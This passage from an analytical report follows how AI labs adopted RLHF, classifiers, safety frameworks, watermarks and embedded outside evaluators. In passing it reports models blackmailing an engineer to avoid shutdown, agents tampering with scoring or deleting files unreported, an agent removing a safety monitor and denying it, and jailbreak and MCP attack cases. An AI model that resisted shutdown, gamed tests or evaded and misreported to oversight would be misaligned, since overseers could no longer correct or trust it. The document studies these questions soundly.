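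The threat to quit is also limited because each employee can carry it out only once. After leaving, they can speak more freely, but they can no longer add a safeguard or check whether the company keeps a promise. Employees can speak out while staying, as Hubinger did, but this depends on what the employer tolerates and what they are allowed to disclose.

The case for staying at a lab is therefore strongest for people who can change a default, run a test that can stop a launch, or bargain as part of a large group. People whose warnings rarely affect a decision have much less reason to stay. They are more like DNSSEC's supporters outside the registries, and may well have more influence at an evaluator or an organisation that builds tools for every lab.

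## Alignment methods that AI labs adopted because they improved the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needed little advocacy inside AI labs because it made their models much easier to use. Researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind introduced its modern form in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. In 2022, OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a language model that continued text well but followed instructions poorly. When someone asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it gave ideas for other stories instead.

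### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request, for 33,000 requests. From these rankings OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer.
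3. The model answered 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. GPT-3 did better when the request included worked examples, but the contractors still chose InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

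The judges were people OpenAI selected and instructed, not paying customers. But contractors who supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, and the results were nearly the same for requests that customers had sent to GPT-3.

Training InstructGPT took about 1.8 per cent of the computation used for GPT-3. Leike's guess of 5 to 20 per cent of the development cost is higher, presumably because it includes people's time. The training improved the model for OpenAI's customers more than making it a hundred times larger did.

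Plain RLHF also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last stage of training. The model then beat GPT-3 at sentence completion but stayed behind on the other tests. They also tried the simpler remedy of increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this recovered less of the lost ability and considerably reduced the reward.

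Most customers would hardly have noticed the losses, which were mostly on tasks that researchers measured. Classification and question answering, which benchmarks often test, made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming, where customers saw the benefit, made up about 57 per cent.

Later models lost less capability from alignment training. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025) quotes a 2022 finding by Anthropic that its alignment training improved the capabilities of large models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives an average score on multiple-choice exams of 73.7 per cent before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after it. However, the same report shows that GPT-4's confidence in an answer was a good guide to whether the answer was right before RLHF, and a much worse one afterwards.

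### Why every lab took it up

A company can hardly sell a base model as an assistant. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way as InstructGPT, and when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, rivals saw from its popularity what customers wanted. OpenAI had already published the method, including how much data each step needed, so rivals could copy it. Researchers also took their knowledge to rivals. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had moved to Anthropic by the time it appeared, and her co-author Jan Leike followed in 2024.

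The method soon became routine. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, presents it as an ordinary step in building an assistant. Many labs now let an AI model supply some of the feedback, which is cheaper than paying people.

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argues that the labs use RLHF because competition requires it, whether or not they care about alignment. The labs' internal reasons are mostly not public, but the pattern of adoption supports this. Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek have very different attitudes to AI risk, and all of them have trained models on preference data. If concern about risk were the main motive, the less worried companies would probably have skipped this training.

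Labs adopted RLHF because it improved their products, so its adoption doesn't show that they adopted all the safety its inventors wanted. Ouyang and colleagues let InstructGPT produce harmful or dishonest text if a user asked for it. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but about as toxic without that instruction. When explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions.

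Training on human approval can also reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical essay, traces the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which in effect rewarded answers that pleased them. OpenAI acted within days because the fault was obvious to millions of people, many of whom mocked it.

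### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't always work, because people find *jailbreaks*, wordings that get past the refusal. A screening classifier separately checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything it recognises as dangerous. Anthropic builds its Constitutional Classifiers from a written list of allowed and forbidden topics. A language model turns the list into many thousands of example conversations, which Anthropic uses to train the classifiers.

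The first prototype was hard to get past, but it refused far too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic's later papers report much lower costs:

| Version | Extra computing power in use | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more |
| January 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% |

At the rates in the table, extra refusals on a service that handles a million requests a day would fall from about 3,800 to about 500. The 2025 version had already cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Most of the later saving in compute came from checking in stages. The first test uses very little compute because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. It checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute.

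An overhead of 23.7 per cent is well above the level at which programmers stopped adopting protections against memory errors. Anthropic's safety framework called for stronger protection, however, so the company switched on classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, months before it published the design with lower overhead. It limited the overhead by screening only for help with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI introduced two-stage screening for biological threats that summer. Google and xAI also filter some requests, though the labs' systems cover different things.

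Classifiers fit this section's pattern less well than RLHF does. Ordinary customers gain nothing from them and occasionally have an answer blocked. The lab benefits because it can sell a more capable model that it would otherwise have to restrict or withhold. The main model can also discuss chemistry more freely if the classifiers catch the dangerous cases. The classifiers' alignment tax is probably positive but small, and the lab gains enough in return to accept it.

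Labs' safeguards differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success after 50 tries on the OpenAI model or 12 on Google's. These figures cover all of a model's safeguards together, including its own refusals, and a lab may ban an attacker long before the fiftieth try.

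### Teaching a model the reasons for its rules

The original RLHF recipe suited chatbots but became less adequate once models began to act on their own. In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas in which they ran a firm's email or other systems, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this behaviour in Claude 4 to safety training data that consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools.

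The researchers then tested ways to close the gap, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of one.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
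| The same, but the model also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these explained examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| The model advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect. The advice data, which never showed the model itself facing a dilemma, worked as well as the largest set of examples with explanations, using one twenty-eighth of the text. The most important step in producing the advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

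Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Giving a model the reasons for a behaviour may help because the same behaviour can follow from quite different values. In another experiment, Anthropic trained each model on documents that offered a different explanation for the same cheese preferences, then gave all the models identical examples of those preferences. The models showed different values on subjects such as art and transport, in line with the explanation each was trained on. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* makes a similar argument for explaining the company's intentions at length, which the company expects to make good values more likely.

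Anthropic has used these methods in every model released since Claude Opus 4.5. They require a few million tokens, compared with trillions in pre-training, so the extra compute is negligible, and business customers have an obvious reason to want the result. Kutasov and colleagues hope other labs will apply similar techniques, but warn that details of Anthropic's training setup may matter in ways they haven't documented.

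### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values, and said it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly meet situations their instructions don't address, so they need to understand people's intentions and values.

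The timing suggests that Anthropic had some influence, since OpenAI announced the change less than six months after *Teaching Claude Why*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), likens the change to Anthropic's approach. Two OpenAI employees had shown interest in that approach when Anthropic released Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz's *Claude's Constitutional Structure* quotes Boaz Barak as looking forward to "reading it deeply" and Jason Wolfe as hoping to see more open debate and to keep learning.

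But OpenAI had its own reasons and earlier work. In 2024 it introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the text of its safety rules and reason about them before it answers. It has also used reinforcement learning to strengthen particular good traits in realistic situations, which improved results on 44 of 53 evaluations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training* describes that method as sharply different from Anthropic's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds that the new Model Spec still relies on principles and rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character. He thinks the two have, if anything, moved further apart.

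Influence is therefore plausible but undocumented. Both labs had built agents for which training designed for chat was no longer enough, and they could have reached similar conclusions separately. OpenAI also hasn't yet adopted the new methods in any strong sense. It is still testing them and admits that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

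### How rivals adopted the Model Context Protocol

OpenAI openly adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools. MCP isn't an alignment method, but its adoption shows how quickly a lab will use a rival's work when the benefit is clear.

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each pairing of a model with a tool might need its own connector, so five models and 100 tools could require 500 connectors. With MCP, each model and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 105 implementations. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI began to support it across its products in March 2025. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to models, by February 2026. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

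One of Anthropic's own products could use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) from the start, so toolmakers didn't have to wait for other labs to support it. In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation that it set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies. This presumably made rivals less worried that Anthropic would change the protocol in its own favour.

Security developed more slowly. The optional access controls were often faulty, and the official catalogue of servers was not due to scan their code until a later version. One unofficial server for sending email behaved normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' messages to an outsider.

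In April 2026, OX Security pointed out a weakness in how MCP starts a tool server on the user's own computer. The software runs a command from a settings file without checking it, so anyone who can alter the file can run whatever they like. One proposed remedy was to start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers have to protect them. The remedy would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer had published a description in the required form.

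Anthropic's position is defensible, since many programs trust their own settings files. But the dispute shows how quickly a popular protocol becomes hard to change. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim to have measured a security deficit in MCP. They also note that some attacks exploit weaknesses in the models themselves, which no protocol can fix. Still, the labs and toolmakers got most of MCP's benefit as soon as the connection worked, without having to secure it first.

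### Does alignment pay for itself?

AE Studio compares alignment to solar power, which people once dismissed as an expensive luxury but which is now often the cheapest option. Its essay lists ten studies in which alignment techniques made models more capable. In one, averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF recovered much of the lost ability while preserving most of the alignment.

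Several of the other examples are techniques for checking each step of a calculation or improving an answer over several attempts. A lab would want these even if it had no interest in alignment. If any method that makes a model more accurate counts as alignment, it is not surprising that alignment improves performance. One reader asked whether a government that subsidised alignment could tell it apart from ordinary product development. AE Studio itself says such methods are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may find new ways around human oversight.

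Cheating by agents is a fairer test of the claim, because customers don't want it. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

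| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell many of their agents to businesses. This is consistent with alignment being profitable, but the other developers want business customers too, and all of them train their models with some kind of feedback. Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. A lab's adoption of a general method is therefore weak evidence of how a particular model behaves.

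Customers may not punish cheating as much as one would expect, because successful cheating looks like honest work. A programmer who checks only whether the software passes its tests won't notice if the agent changed the tests. In training, an agent can likewise earn rewards by fooling the automatic scoring. Kutasov and colleagues say that teaching Claude reasons would not prevent this. Developers also have to make sure their rewards favour honest work, which means finding the faults in many training tasks.

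Low rates in Gray Swan's scenarios don't guarantee honesty elsewhere. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In October, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Such cases are part of why petty cheating matters. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is a warning about larger problems where the stakes are higher.

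Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* reports more encouraging results. The effects of its best methods carried over to unfamiliar situations, but the paper also contains signs of the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in a story had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 answered questions about Claude's beliefs differently from questions about its own.

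A lab can also fix the behaviour that a test measures without changing the model's other behaviour much. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like those in its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Opus 4.5, which had instead learned from the reasons for behaving well, scored zero. A customer comparing the two scores would have seen almost no difference, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the test.

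## Safety practices that cost AI labs speed, users or secrecy

Businesses want agents that don't cheat, even if they can't always tell which ones do, but some safety practices have no such appeal to customers. A hidden mark in a chatbot's writing helps teachers and editors but deters people who want to pass the text off as their own. A safety framework can delay the release of a profitable model, and outside evaluators may learn secrets that would help a rival.

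### The watermark OpenAI kept back

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random. A text watermark makes the draw depend on a secret key. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on the problem at OpenAI, described one such scheme in 2022:

1. A formula combines the key with the last few tokens to give each candidate token $i$ a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. Without the key, these numbers look random.
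2. The model writes the token with the highest value of $r_i^{1/p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the token's probability.
3. To test a text, someone with the key works out the number for each token in it. The numbers average about 0.5 in ordinary writing and more in watermarked writing.

Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.8 and "large" 0.2, and the numbers drawn for them are 0.5 and 0.9. Their scores are then 0.42 and 0.59, so the model writes "large". Over many draws it would still choose "big" 80 per cent of the time, so readers shouldn't notice any change in the writing.

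In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's watermarking tool had been ready for about a year. The tool detected ChatGPT's writing 99.9 per cent of the time if the text was long enough. In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in 2023, people favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. But when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival's product didn't.

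These users were comparing ChatGPT with an unmarked rival, so how many users OpenAI would lose by adding a watermark depends on what other labs do. If every popular chatbot marked its text, users who disliked the mark would have fewer alternatives, though some could still run an open model on their own computers. The survey probably overstates the loss, because people can say they would leave and then stay.

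OpenAI also gave serious reasons for withholding the watermark that had nothing to do with losing users. The watermark survived light paraphrasing, but people could remove it by translating the text or having another model rewrite it, so it would mainly catch careless cheats. OpenAI also worried that it would stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. The reporting shows that the fear of losing users contributed to the decision, but not how much.

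Google made the opposite choice with its watermark, SynthID, which it added to text in the Gemini app in 2024. Google's researchers then described a trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses in the journal *Nature*. Users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Google also released the code, so other developers could use the method for free.

A watermark therefore barely reduces the quality of a lab's output. Google switched SynthID on by default for text long before many people could use it to detect anything. It may have risked losing fewer users than OpenAI would have, because at first outsiders had no tool for checking whether Gemini had written a text, so students had little reason to fear that a teacher would detect the watermark. In May 2025 Google announced a detector, but initially offered it only to a limited group of testers.

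By the end of 2025 OpenAI still hadn't released its text watermark. The comparison has since become less useful as evidence about voluntary adoption, because a lab that marks its text in Europe may now be doing so to comply with the EU's AI Act. From August 2026 the Act requires providers to mark generated text so that software can recognise it, with extra time for systems already on the market.

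### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had helped develop the idea. The policy set out levels of danger that a model might reach and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became too dangerous for its existing protections, and to resume only when it had better ones.

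OpenAI published a safety framework in December 2023. Google followed in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Several developers that made promises there, including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, published theirs around the agreed deadline of February 2025. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

Frameworks spread quickly partly because they are easy to publish, and a company that has made a promise in front of governments would be embarrassed not to produce one. Following a framework can be much harder, especially if it means holding back a finished model.

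The study of earlier promises that Bengio and colleagues mention is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They scored the companies using a detailed scheme based on eight commitments. The companies earned just over half of the available points on average, and OpenAI came first with 83 per cent.

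Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17 per cent on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores measure openness as well as compliance, since companies may do more than they disclose and have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. But rivals can't tell whether a company that says nothing has kept its promise.

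In 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored only 52 per cent. SaferAI judged what the companies had promised, not whether they did it, so even a company that kept every promise would fall well short of SaferAI's standards.

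Safety frameworks sometimes change what a lab does. Anthropic's framework led it to put expensive classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra this autumn after the model failed its safety tests.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Three leading labs have since made some of their promises depend on what others do. In February 2025 Google added a warning that its precautions would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and said its adoption of the framework might depend on whether they did.

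OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and still keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training on its own. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

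This reasoning has some merit, because in Gan's model a lab that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common limit would. But it still achieves something, and each lab has an interest in believing that its own restraint would be useless. If every lab can relax its rules because of the least careful one, the frameworks offer the least protection when competition is most intense.

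A conditional promise can also raise standards. Anthropic's new policy promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, so an improvement at another lab should lead to one at Anthropic. As in the two-lab game, this works only if each lab can see what the others are actually doing, which a published framework doesn't show.

### When the promises became law

Three American states have turned parts of these frameworks into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

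In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law that applies from the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

A law that requires a lab to follow its own framework also gives the lab a reason to promise less, because a vague promise is harder to break. When Anthropic rewrote its policy weeks after California's law took effect, it cited competition, and nothing public shows that the law influenced the change. Audits like those in Illinois would at least make it harder for a lab to satisfy the law with a document alone.

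### Evaluators inside the labs

Some labs let outsiders see unreleased models before any law required it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before answering.

On 12 September Amodei made a much bigger promise, to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. OpenAI's chief executive said the same day that his company would match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

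Anthropic put its promise into effect on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

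Anthropic does not give METR customer data, legally privileged information or, in most cases, the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because METR also works with other labs and its staff might reveal a secret by accident, and because Anthropic thinks such details seldom matter for judging risk. The six METR staff involved also work separately from the rest of METR.

Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. At the lowest level, Anthropic chooses what the evaluator sees and has to approve publication. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator with employee-like access, and it has the same publication rights as evaluators at the middle level.

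OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out two of the arrangements in some detail:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
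|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected alignment evaluations |
| What the lab can remove | Information in set categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
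| Other limits on publication | None announced; Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three evaluators can say publicly if the lab's restrictions affected their conclusions. Readers may therefore learn that something important is missing, even if they don't learn what it is.

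OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It can ask for more information, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee with a complaint about the company is unlikely to take it to Apollo.

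METR has more freedom than Transluce in one respect. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

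OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That may well happen, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not yet agreed on anything beyond that intention.

### What the evaluators could publish

METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's internal risk report under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

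According to 春夏冬, METR agreed in its review that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. METR also doubted that Anthropic's method would have reliably detected a high risk.

The confidential version of the risk report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the published version suggested, and they recommended that Anthropic release four of the details it had left out.

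Even when a lab gives outside reviewers access, it may still keep evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

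For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is broader than the set categories in its October announcement, so the announcement does not fully describe what METR can publish in practice.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. In Ding's model, a public warning can make a rival speed up, and a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI in its research could have a similar effect. But a lab could use the same argument to hide evidence that would embarrass it, and outsiders can't tell the motive for a particular redaction. An evaluator that has seen the evidence can judge the motive and tell outsiders, if the lab lets it comment.

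Letting in evaluators can also bring a lab unwelcome publicity. According to NPR, METR's findings increased concern that leading labs are close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and led to calls for new regulation. A lab that cooperates may therefore give its critics evidence for stricter rules, while a more secretive rival avoids the attention.

### Who the evaluators depend on

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

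The last objection is the most serious for a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, as Anthropic can. The complaint about social ties is harder to weigh. Few people can judge how a leading model might deceive its developers, and many of them have worked with or near the labs, though METR's reviews so far don't read as if it were afraid to offend Anthropic.

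Outside evaluators can also depend on AI labs for money. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although Anthropic would prefer a shared fund or government money in the long run. Anthropic is also discussing trials that METR and other non-profits would pay for themselves. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but it does accept computing power, equipment and office space.

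Anthropic has proposed making some of this compulsory. The Decoder reports that its suggested rules would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to publish a separate proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

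A company that already has evaluators would benefit from such a rule because its rivals would have to take on the same burden. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to ask for the rule, though the rule could still be good.

Useful evaluation also requires more than good access. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told a conference in October that evaluators need suitable expertise, and that their results are hard to compare if each uses a different method. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the programmes may achieve little if the findings do not affect a lab's decisions. None of the announced terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a model's training or release.

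### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

OpenAI clearly followed Anthropic in making the pledge, because Altman said he would match it on the same day Amodei made it. OpenAI's reasons are less clear, but one likely motive was to compete for a reputation as the responsible lab, which it needed more than usual. NPR notes that Altman made his promise after details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face.

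The US government also played a part. Both labs had promised, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. When OpenAI announced its four agreements, it presented them as meeting this commitment and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from that stronger pledge, but he still welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing the company to start one.

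OpenAI's actions partly show which motives were at work. Rivalry explains the speed of Altman's reply. If rivalry had still been the main motive in November, OpenAI would presumably have offered access closer to Anthropic's. Its narrower terms fit better with a desire to meet the accord's looser wording while protecting its secrets, but they also fit with ordinary caution about a new programme. OpenAI has not published its internal reasons.

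Staff pressure may have contributed at both labs, and to the call for a slowdown, but no public evidence shows how much. Outside evaluation was already spreading before September. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot early in the year without waiting for a rival's pledge. Anthropic's pledge mainly raised the level of access that others could be asked to match.

### What competitors may agree on

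Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. They could provide the check that two labs need to trust each other to keep an agreement. But competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits and harms to competition. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that most joint safety work might well survive this test, but that fear of a lawsuit can discourage it anyway.

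In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems. They used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests the companies may have been worried about how antitrust regulators would view access to unreleased ones. If so, that worry made the tests less useful, because the best time to find a dangerous fault is before release.

A joint pause is much riskier legally than joint testing. Suppose several labs agree that if one finds a dangerous capability, all of them will stop developing that kind of model until they have suitable safeguards. A safety researcher would see this as a precaution, but a court could see it as competitors agreeing to limit output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act.

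Felstead finds a similar problem in OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A company can stop competing on its own, but it can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two would then have an agreement. The clause is so vague that OpenAI may never have to carry it out.

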